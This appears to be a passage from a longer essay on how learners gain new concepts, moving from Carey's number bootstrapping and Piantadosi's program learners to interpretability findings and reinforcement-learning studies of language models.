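The psychologist Susan Carey (2004) offers the most detailed account of a learner that seems to gain a way of representing that it lacked. Her example is the positive integers. Infants have some sense of number, but neither of the two main systems behind it can represent exactly seven. One estimates quantities, so a six-month-old can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. The other tracks individual objects, up to three or four at a time.

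On Carey's account, children get from there to the integers as follows:

1. They memorise "one, two, three, four, five, six" as they would a nursery rhyme. They know the order of the words but not what the words mean.
2. They learn that "one" goes with a single object, and some months later that "two" goes with a pair. They do this by matching the objects in front of them to a small set held in mind. A child at this stage can hand over two toys on request, but grabs a handful if someone asks for five.
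3. They learn "three", and sometimes "four", in the same way. By then about a year has passed.
4. They notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set.
5. They extend this to the rest of the list. At around three and a half, they suddenly understand all the number words they can recite.

Carey calls this bootstrapping. The memorised list of number words had an order but no quantities attached, and the child could represent quantities only for sets of up to three or four. In effect, Carey denies the second premise, because on her account the memorised words are placeholders for concepts the child can't yet express. Carey (2014) claims that this kind of learning increases expressive power.

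The difficulty is in the last two steps. Lance Rips and his colleagues pointed out that to infer that the next word always means one more, the child must be able to think of "one more than $n$" for any $n$, which is most of the concept of a positive integer. The first few number words also fit other systems, such as one in which the numbers start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. If children never consider that system, something must already be steering them towards the integers.

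The philosopher Georges Rey, following Fodor, argues that children could express the integers all along and that bootstrapping merely brings this ability into use. Carey replied that this makes having a concept "unproblematic, but empty", because if a child has every concept she could ever develop, even the strongest opponent of innate ideas will agree that she was born with them all. The two sides therefore partly disagree about what "having" a concept means. Their disagreement about number is more substantive, and Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination*, also doubts that children get to the integers by the analogy Carey describes.

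### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) turned the idea into a working program in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*. Their learner looks for a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. It builds candidates from about 15 basic operations, none of which means "one more than". Some recognise sets of one, two or three objects, some take objects out of a set or combine sets, and some supply logic such as "if" and "not". Another gives the next word on the memorised list. A candidate may also call itself (recursion).

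The learner scores each candidate $L$ with Bayes' rule:

$$P(L\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;P(\text{data}\mid L)\times P(L)$$

The first factor is higher for candidates that predict which words people use for which sets. The second is higher for short candidates and lower for those that use recursion. The researchers generated pairs of words and sets as data, matching each word's frequency to that in recorded speech to children aged 20 to 40 months. They picked the word at random in about a quarter of the pairs.

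With little data, the best candidate knew only "one". As examples accumulated, it gave way to a candidate that knew "two" as well, and then "three". Then a quite different program took over, and after 200 examples the three highest-scoring candidates all named every set correctly. In words, the winner was:

*If the set has one object, answer "one". Otherwise take an object away, name the set that is left, and answer with the next word on the list.*

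Given three toys, the program removes one at a time until a single toy is left, which it names "one". It then moves one word along the list of number words for each toy it removed, to "two" and then "three". The learner chose this program because it covered all the numbers and was only slightly longer than a list of special cases.

To test the objection about numbers that start again, the researchers also labelled the sets with a system that restarts after five, and the same learner acquired that system. With other data, it learned the difference between singular and plural. So the integers were no more built in than these alternatives, and the learner selected them because they fit ordinary data and were shorter to write down.

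This is a good answer to the charge that bootstrapping is circular, but the order of the stages depends partly on choices the researchers made. They gave the learner ready-made tests for sets of one, two and three, and they set the penalty on recursion by hand. A very wide range of penalties gave the right pattern, but without a penalty the learner switched to counting almost as soon as it had learned "one", and with an extreme penalty it got stuck at "four" for a long time. Unlike Carey's child, the learner changes programs only because its data include larger number words that its current program can't explain, so it would never learn to count from the first three words alone.

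The model doesn't refute Fodor either. The winning program was among the possible combinations from the start, and Piantadosi and colleagues attribute its novelty to how old parts interact. The search could still have missed it. The system that restarts after five was so complex that the researchers had to adjust the search to propose the right kind of recursion more often.

### Logic from operations that contain none

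The counting program began with "if", "and" and "not". Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, argues that a learner could do without even those, because a symbol gets its meaning from how other operations act on it.

He illustrates this with negative numbers in a computer. A processor that works with five binary digits stores 5 as 00101. To get −5, it swaps the zeros and ones, which gives 11010, and adds 1, which gives 11011. Adding 1 to −5 gives 11100, the pattern for −4. Adding 5 to −5 gives 100000, but the processor has room for only five digits, so it keeps 00000. The pattern 11011 stands for −5 because it behaves as −5 should under addition, not because anything in the circuits is negative. On a machine with different conventions, the same pattern could stand for 27.

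Piantadosi builds his theory on combinatory logic, a system that mathematicians developed in the 1920s. It can get by with two operations, K and S, which only discard, copy and regroup whatever comes after them:

$$K\,x\,y \to x \qquad\qquad S\,x\,y\,z \to x\,z\,(y\,z)$$

K keeps the first of two items. The combination S K keeps the second, because $S\,K\,x\,y$ becomes $K\,y\,(x\,y)$, which becomes $y$. In the standard encoding, K stands for "true" and S K for "false", and "$p$ and $q$" is written $p\;q\;(S\,K)$. It works in every case:

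| $p$ | $q$ | "$p$ and $q$" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $K\;K\;(S\,K)$ | $K$, true |
| true | false | $K\;(S\,K)\;(S\,K)$ | $S\,K$, false |
| false | true | $(S\,K)\;K\;(S\,K)$ | $S\,K$, false |
| false | false | $(S\,K)\;(S\,K)\;(S\,K)$ | $S\,K$, false |

The expression for "$p$ and $q$" picks out $q$ if $p$ is true and "false" if $p$ is false. It is built from two operations, K and S, neither of which has anything to do with truth. Longer combinations of the two can express any program. Piantadosi's software searches for combinations that behave like a given set of facts, and it learned to represent logic, numbers, family trees and several kinds of grammar.

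A Turing-universal system can carry out every possible computation, given enough time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi think the human mind is Turing-universal, partly because people can learn to operate and reason about such systems. If so, Fodor is right that learning adds no expressive power in principle, but only because there is none left to add. Real minds have limited memory, so his conclusion doesn't apply to them in the same way. For example, a learner that can combine at most five symbols at a time can't directly build a structure with six parts. But if it names two groups of three symbols, it can combine the two names to build the six-part structure.

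Names also shorten the search. With 20 basic operations there are about $10^{39}$ sequences of length 30. If a learner has added ten useful names and can write the same program with five symbols, it has only about 24 million sequences to consider. DreamCoder, a program published in 2021, works on this principle. It solves some problems, adds the pieces that its solutions share to its library, and goes on to harder problems.

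### Having a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi therefore suggest asking how much of a concept a learner has, instead of whether it has it. Let $T(c)$ be the information needed to specify concept $c$, and $R(c)$ the information the learner still has to get from outside. Then

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c)-R(c)$$

Rule and Piantadosi explain this with word processors and *The Hobbit*, whose text contains about 587,000 bits of information. On an ordinary word processor, a typist can produce the book but has to supply practically all of that information. Another word processor has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, so the typist only has to supply their order, which takes $\log_2 19!$, or about 57 bits. With one button for each of the 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but that figure comes from natural logarithms.)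 These machines can all express the same texts, but they differ enormously in how much of *The Hobbit* they contain.

The distinction is useful for AI, although $T$ and $R$ would be hard to measure for a real concept in a real brain, and a follower of Fodor could say that it changes the subject. Yang's 1,000 examples could turn a pretrained model into a competitive reasoner because the model needed so little from outside. The same examples would do almost nothing for a network with random weights, even though the same weight settings are possible for both.

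### What universal approximation leaves out

People sometimes cite universal approximation theorems as proof that neural networks can learn anything. George Cybenko proved a well-known one in 1989. Take any continuous function $g$ on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error $\varepsilon$, however small. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer of $N$ units that stays within the margin everywhere in that range:

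$$\Big|\,g(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,f(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\Big|<\varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the simple function in each unit, $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the weights into and out of unit $i$, and $b_i$ is an adjustable offset. The idea behind the proof is that each unit can contribute a small step or bend, and enough of these added together can follow any curve.

The theorem sets no limit on $N$, the number of units. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its range and falls back to 0 over the second. Two units can compute it if $f$ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each time the output is fed back through the function, the number of straight pieces in the graph doubles, so applying the function 20 times produces a zigzag of 1,048,576 pieces. A network with 20 layers of two units each can compute this zigzag exactly. Although both designs are universal,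 a network with one hidden layer gains at most one piece from each extra unit, so it would need over a million units, which is impractical.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range or longer than the network was built for. A network could satisfy it by storing something close to a table of answers, without any method that carries over to new cases. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate question, as it was for parity and for Bai and colleagues' multiplication networks.

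### Following a ball under five cups

Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra depended on another limit, the number of steps a transformer can take in a row. A game with five cups, A to E, and a ball under A illustrates this limit. Someone swaps the cups two at a time, and the task is to say where the ball ends up.

| Places swapped | Order of the cups | Place of the ball |
|---|---|---|
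| (start) | A B C D E | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | B E A C D | 3 |

The order of the swaps matters. The same four in reverse would leave the ball in place 2, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. A person updates the ball's position after every swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately reads all the swaps in parallel and must combine them within its fixed number of layers.

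The network can save layers by merging swaps in pairs. The first two swaps move a cup from place 1 to place 5, and the last two move a cup from place 5 to place 3, so the ball goes from 1 to 5 to 3. Four swaps take two rounds of merging, and 1,024 take ten. Each time the sequence doubles, the network needs another round, so with this method a network with a fixed number of layers can't track the ball through a long enough sequence.

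There is probably no method that avoids this. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can do no more than a certain class of shallow circuits, whose depth stays the same however long the input is. In the 1980s David Barrington had shown that rearranging five objects is as hard as any problem in a class of somewhat deeper circuits. Most experts believe that the shallow circuits can't solve all of those problems, but nobody has proved it. With four cups or fewer, shallow circuits are enough. (The difference between four and five has the same mathematical source as the lack of a general formula for equations of the fifth degree.)

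A model can overcome this obstacle by writing down the order of the cups after each swap. It then only has to find the last order it wrote, read the next swap and write the result. A few layers can do that, using the text as memory between steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve problems like this one at any length if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input, but that it gains little from a much smaller number. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found in 2024 experiments that shallow transformers followed rearrangements far more accurately when they wrote out the steps.

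So the participant who told Byrnes that written reasoning removes the limit on steps in a row was right about what a model can express. But someone still has to provide examples of useful steps, or a reward that leads the model to them. A failure in practice may also have little to do with the theoretical limit. In the cups example, ten rounds of merging would cover a thousand swaps, and large models have many more than ten layers. If such a model loses track of the ball after twenty swaps, it probably never learned the merging method in training.

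### What a system could do and what it can afford

Once a model can write notes and read them back without limit, it is Turing-universal in principle, and Fodor's argument no longer rules out any computable method. The model could carry out the brain's learning algorithm step by step in its notes if it had a description of the algorithm. But if it needed one written word for each operation and wrote 100 words a second, reproducing one second of brain activity ($10^{15}$ operations, by Erdil's estimate) would take more than 300,000 years.

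So it is not enough to say, in defence of AI systems, that they can express a method. Roman numerals can express 407, but they are a poor way to do long multiplication. To track the cups through 1,000 swaps, a system that writes out every order needs 1,000 lines, while one that can run programs needs only a short loop. A system trained to merge swaps inside its layers wouldn't have to write anything, but its training would first have to find that method.

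When people supply a method, such as the two-dimensional grid for multiplication, they often change which solutions training can find or which are practical for the system to run, but not which it could express. Byrnes's doubts about language models are best read the same way. Notes could in principle stand in for changes to the weights, so his case depends on whether a model would ever come up with good enough notes and whether it could use them efficiently enough.

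## What trained networks have worked out without being shown

Researchers can check whether a trained network has learned a general method by examining how it computes its answers. In several cases they have found a general method that nobody programmed into the network or described to it, but in others the network gave accurate answers without one.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example is a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). In addition modulo 113, the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

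When they analysed the weights, they found that the network turns numbers into angles. With a modulus of 5, the method is easy to follow by hand. Each step around the circle is then 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are about (−0.809, −0.588) for 3 and (0.309, −0.951) for 4. It combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

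$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b=(-0.809)(0.309)-(-0.588)(-0.951)=-0.809$$

$$\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b=(-0.588)(0.309)+(-0.809)(-0.951)=0.588$$

This is the point at 144°, two steps around the circle, and 3 + 4 does equal 2 modulo 5. To choose its answer, the network gives every candidate a score, the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the result. A perfect match scores 1. It also repeats the calculation on circles with other step sizes and adds up the scores:

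| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with steps of 72° | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with steps of 144° | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The extra circles matter more with 113 numbers, because on any single circle the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network used five circles. Removing those five from its calculations reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance.

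Mathematicians have known these formulas for centuries, but nobody gave them to the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts work by Zhong and colleagues, who called the rotation method the "clock" and also found networks that used a different method, the "pizza". They showed that one network can run several methods in parallel.

People did give the network one important but very general hint. They included a penalty on large weights in the training objective, and without some restraint of this kind the network never got past memorising the sums it had seen. The penalty favoured small weights but did not specify the use of circles.

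### Why a gradual gain can look sudden

A network trained on sums got all of them right early on but still failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. This late jump, which researchers call grokking, looks from outside like sudden insight.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the network had learned the rotation method gradually. Once they knew the five circles, they went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only those circles, and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily, starting well before the test score jumped. The network first memorised the sums, then built up the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The test score jumped during this last phase, when the method was already in place.

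Coarse scoring can produce the same illusion. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of a mark is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance of getting each step right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the problem | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

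A low benchmark score is weak evidence that a model lacks a method entirely. On a task with ten steps that must all be right, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per step has learned a lot, but its score rises only from about 0.1% to 3%. Improving from 70% to 90% per step raises the score from 3% to 35%. Nanda and colleagues point to a similar pattern in language models, whose scores on many benchmarks jump as the models get bigger, while their error in predicting the next word falls smoothly.

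### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses prompts in which each line of invented words is followed by a label. Lines of words like "kludom" and "trolom" are labelled "quil", and lines of words like "tratak" and "grodak" are labelled "zorp". Twelve such lines are followed by "grinom blorom skedom", and the right answer is "quil" because the words end in "-om". The model can't have memorised this rule, since it exists only in the prompt.

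Clune wanted to design an outer loop that would produce learners. Nobody had to design one for language models, because predicting text already rewards a model for picking up whatever is peculiar to each document. It is harder to explain how the model does this. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) lists learning procedures that researchers have looked for, including gradient descent, which trains the network's own weights in small corrective steps.

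A general method of this kind can also disappear again. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model that has to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each training sequence comes from one of a fixed set of "topics", and each topic has its own probabilities for the $K$ possible symbols. For a topic the model has never met, the best it can do after $t$ symbols is to count:

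$$P(\text{next symbol is } a)=\frac{(\text{number of times } a \text{ has appeared})+1}{t+K}$$

With three possible symbols, if "a" makes up four of the first ten, the counting method gives "a" a probability of 5/13, or 38%. The model can also memorise the training topics and identify which one applies. In the theory, the counting method becomes available early in training. The memorising method appears only when there are more training symbols than numbers needed to describe all the topics, and from then on the model gets worse at new topics.

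This reverses the order seen in modular addition, probably because memorising the topics improves predictions on the training data, whereas memorising sums is no more accurate than computing them with rotations and needs larger weights. In both cases the general method lasted only if the objective favoured it.

### Variable binding in a language model

Gary Marcus and others have argued that a network cannot reason abstractly without built-in machinery for symbols. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on simple patterns such as ABA and ABB, where each letter can stand for any syllable. Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave much the same test to Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). A prompt might contain "cat lamp cat" and "river seven river", then "moss king", which the model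 should complete with "moss". The model was right 95% of the time, and it could not rely on associations between the words because they were random.

The researchers traced the answer through three groups of attention heads:

1. In early layers, heads compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
2. In middle layers, other heads use these marks to predict that the missing word is, say, an A.
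3. In late layers, a third group finds the word that fills role A in the unfinished example, which is "moss".

The last step is much like the way an ordinary computer looks up a variable.

To confirm this, the researchers compared pairs of prompts in which the same word played different roles, as "cat" does at the end of "cat lamp cat" and "lamp cat cat". They copied the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other. The model's preference shifted towards the answer that fitted the other pattern, which would not have happened if the heads had stored only the word. Switching off the most important heads in any one group soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the least relevant heads from the same layers to do as much damage.

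So training on text produced a working form of variable binding without anybody adding a component for it. It is less tidy than Smolensky's, because the marks for A and B keep some trace of the actual word. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The test also covers only two very short patterns, and nested structure would be much harder. The network did end up with something like symbols, as Marcus thought it must, but people didn't have to build them in.

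People may have built a solution to binding into these networks without noticing. Attention compares items by multiplying their representations, and it keeps what it uses for matching separate from what it retrieves. People designed both features, and both are useful for binding. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether these features were necessary by training small networks from scratch on similar patterns. They calculated the average difference between a network's internal activity for ABA and for ABB, added it to the activity for a new example, and counted how often the network's answer switched to the one for the other pattern.

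Removing features of attention one at a time made little difference. A plain network with no attention flipped its answer every time in all five training runs, though it took about twice as long to train. Flipping depended on the variety of the data. With 50 different words, the answer never flipped when the network first became accurate. With 100 words it flipped 5% of the time, and with 500 or more it nearly always did. Using ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%. The results were similar when the networks had to bind names to descriptions, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall".

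Li and Webb also trained networks on words that only ever played one role, then swapped the roles in the test. Networks trained on 100 words failed, but those trained on 10,000 handled the swap, including the plain network. A better architecture was the proposed cure for the network that trains on odd binary numbers and learns to end every number in 1, but in this test more varied data was enough.

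These results call for some caution. The small networks reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama3-70B and did the rest by another method. Because there were only two patterns, a single internal yes-or-no signal would also pass the flip test, and such a signal is far simpler than a general system of symbols. The plain network also has a fixed number of input slots, so it couldn't apply its method to a longer text. Finally, Li and Webb drew new words for every example so that no particular word would give the answer away, which hinted at the solution, though much more vaguely than the targets that produced grid cells.

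### A shared workspace

Internal variables are useful for binding, and reasoning in several steps also needs somewhere to hold intermediate results. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) that training had produced such a place. They took the idea from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this shared information to an image that pops into one's head, and contrasts it with the unnoticed activity that controls posture and breathing.

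To find it, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at each layer would affect the chance that the model says a given word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which picks out the words a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in these representations but not in the sentence.

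In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and it gave the country's old currency as the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the whole workspace, the model could still write fluently and understand sentences but struggled with more complex reasoning.

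In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, point out that nothing in the model's training explicitly promoted this division. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, the lead author of the modular addition study, reports that he reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an unrelated model, though he is not convinced by all the finer claims. He adds that a workspace would be useful because many parts of a network may produce and use the same concept, such as "basketball", and it helps if they all encode it the same way, just as programmers agree on a common format.

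People designed part of this workspace. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each word of the text, and every layer is built to read from the list and add to it. Training produced a common format and determined which contents are made widely available. The workspace does not provide the lasting memory that Byrnes thinks language models lack. Dehaene and Naccache list the absence of lasting memory of events among the main differences from a human mind.

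### Reasoning habits from reward alone

Predicting text exposes a model to a great deal of human reasoning, so researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried a different kind of training. They created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that was later updated, this stage used no worked solutions written by people. Simple rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer or code that ran properly, and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

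For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training favours those that did better than the group's average. An answer with reward $r$ gets the score

$$A=\frac{r-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is from the average. The right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

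*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 86.7% when it gave the most common of many answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own report, the released version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 39.2%, so other kinds of training could have produced part of the gain.

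The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over what it had written. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases beginning with "wait" or "alternatively" often mark these reconsiderations. The model learned to check its work without being rewarded for it, because checking led to more right answers, and those were rewarded. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added further training, including some on written examples, to make the model it released, DeepSeek-R1.

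DeepSeek-V3 had probably already learned these habits from human text, which contains many examples of people writing "wait" and correcting themselves.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

That raises the question of what reinforcement learning adds. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by counting the problems they could solve at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem each time, it succeeds at least once with probability

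$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained one always solves 60% of them and never solves the rest. On the first attempt, the trained model solves 60% and the untrained one 5%. After 18 attempts at each problem, both have solved about 60%, and after 100 the untrained model has solved about 99%.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in several families of models and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better when allowed few attempts, and the original models did better when allowed many. The original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers inferred that this kind of training makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new patterns,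 but it doesn't explain how the stronger model acquired them.

Other researchers soon disputed this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that with enough attempts a model will reach some right answers through wrong reasoning. When they counted only solutions whose reasoning was also sound, the trained models kept their lead however many attempts each model was given. They checked the reasoning with another language model, which can itself make mistakes. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide mix of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest.

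*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the same side in its title. A curriculum usually means starting with easier problems. To see why this could help, suppose a problem requires two independent tricks, and a model gets each of them right once in 1,000 attempts. It will solve the problem once in a million attempts, which is too rarely for reward to have any effect. But if training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each trick to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem a quarter of the time, which is often enough for reward to improve it further.

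This also makes the dispute partly about words. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible text, so in one sense no training can add a solution. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure, a model that writes a solution once in 256 attempts lacks only 8 bits of it, and a model that writes it once in a million attempts lacks about 20. Yue and colleagues provide good evidence that reinforcement learning, as commonly used in early 2025, mostly supplied the last few bits. Their results don't establish a limit on what longer training or a better sequence of problems could supply.

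### Accurate orbits without gravity

An accurate network may also have no general method behind its answers. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it learned to predict their paths very well. Kepler could do that too, by fitting ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

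$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

At twice the distance, for example, the force is a quarter as strong. This law also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

The researchers tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law by giving it a small amount of new information and examining how it generalised. It filled in the rest incorrectly, whereas a network that already represented forces should have got it right. They then used a program to find the formula that best described the network's predictions of force, and the formula made no physical sense. They also found that models which do better on this kind of test are easier to adapt to new tasks that depend on the same underlying laws, so the failure matters in practice.

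More data didn't solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces failed to appear even in a network the size of GPT-2 after training on 20 billion tokens, the small units into which a program divides its data. The training objective is a plausible cause. It rewarded correct positions, and a network given a long stretch of a planet's past path can predict the next position from the shape of the curve, without working out why the planet turned. By contrast, the words in Llama3-70B's training text change all the time while the patterns recur, which makes an abstract method useful.

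This was a small network trained on a narrow range of data, so the result is weak evidence that large language models lack a grasp of physics. But it clearly illustrates the second premise in the argument for human ideas, that an objective may fail to reward the method people hoped for. A person who knew Newton's law could easily change the objective to reward predicting forces, but it is harder to say what someone who didn't know the law would change.

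### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune, Stanley and a colleague (2025) suspect that conventional training has a more general flaw. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the activity of every hidden unit can also be displayed as a picture, which shows how the network builds up the image.

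Researchers compared two networks that generate an image of the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and a program mutated the networks behind them, sometimes adding units and connections. Nobody was aiming for a skull. The researchers trained the other network in the usual way, with the finished skull as its target. The Picbreeder network's hidden units mostly represented meaningful parts and symmetries of the image, while in the trained network these were jumbled together. Changing single weights also produced more sensible variations of the image in the Picbreeder network.

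The researchers call the jumble a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea in several unconnected places, and entangled because changing one thing changes others that should be independent. They compare it to messy computer code full of copied passages. If large models are like this inside, they might do well on familiar material and badly at the edges of human knowledge, where there is little text to copy. That would be a serious handicap for a system meant to invent new methods.

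This can be reconciled with the simulations in which evolution usually produced tangled networks. Those networks mostly had one fixed task, as the trained skull network did, and evolution gave them cleaner structure when the task kept changing. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and may have favoured images that varied in interesting ways. The researchers suspect the fixed objective more than the training algorithm, and allow that using ordinary training differently might avoid the problem.

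A network trained on a single image of a skull provides very little evidence about language models. Li and Webb found that variety in the data leads networks to general solutions, and Llama3-70B evidently uses the same heads to bind many different words. The skull and Llama findings are compatible, because a model could have one clean mechanism for binding and a dozen overlapping ones for arithmetic. Nobody has surveyed a large model thoroughly enough to say which is more typical.

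### Training on data that no person wrote

Every language model discussed so far learned from human text, so it is unclear how much of their ability comes from the people who wrote that text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) pretrained without any human text. Tel Aviv University announced the study, a collaboration with Stanford, in November 2026.

Two transformers start with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and each produces a string of bytes. The other transformer, the learner, trains to predict the next byte. The generator earns a reward for programs that help the learner make progress.

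Defining progress was difficult. The researchers first considered rewarding strings that were hard to predict, but a generator can produce those by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They settled on a reward that compares how a string would change the learner's weights with how those weights have changed over the second half of training so far. A string the learner has mastered would hardly change the weights, and noise would push them in unrelated directions, so both earn little. Strings that extend the learner's recent learning earn the most.

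By round 512, the generator had written a program for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Choosing programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech, music and DNA, though it had trained on none of them.

The network also developed in-context learning. With enough examples in the prompt, it was almost perfect at reversing strings and recalling which items were paired. On addition, it copied earlier numbers after a few examples, then became less confident. After about four examples it got the lower half of the binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half right as well. So a network can acquire a general way of learning from examples without any human text, although this one had fewer than 25 million parameters and its tasks were simple.

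What the method can't teach is anything specific to the actual world. Cowsik and colleagues express this by dividing a model's prediction error into parts:

$$\text{error}=E+e_{\text{size}}+e_{\text{facts}}+e_{\text{patterns}}$$

Here $E$ is the error that no model can avoid. The other parts of the error come from the model's limited size, from what it has yet to learn about one particular world, and from what it has yet to learn about patterns common to many worlds. Doubling the model's size, or either kind of knowledge, cuts the corresponding part by a fixed percentage. Running the two networks for longer reduces only the last part. The learner cannot discover through computing alone that Paris is in France, or what the word "giver" means. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reports that the researchers hope the method could still help later models learn faster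 from real data.

In one comparison, a model trained on strings from artificial grammars, which people had designed to resemble the structure of language, predicted text and code better than the self-taught learner did. The self-taught learner was better on images, music and speech. The generator chose the training data, which people usually do, but people still chose the reward after trying several. They also tuned the main settings by checking predictions on web text and DNA.

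### How much people supplied

In all of these cases people defined the search space, usually by fixing an architecture, and in Picbreeder's case by writing the rules for how networks could grow. The answers to the other three questions about human input vary more.

| Case | Who named the gap? | Who set the objective? | Who judged the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | People | People: correct sums and small weights | People, with unseen sums |
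| Learning in the prompt | Nobody needed to | People: predict the next word | People, with new tasks |
| Binding in Llama3-70B | People, but not for this training | People: predict the next word | People, with random words |
| Binding in small networks | People | People: complete patterns of varied words | People, by altering activations |
| Shared workspace | Nobody | People: predict text, then be a good assistant | People, by altering activations |
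| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | People: weak reasoning | People: right answers in the right format | A program, with people's answers |
| Orbits | People | People: correct positions | People, who knew Newton's law |
| Picbreeder's skull | Nobody | No fixed objective | Visitors to the website |
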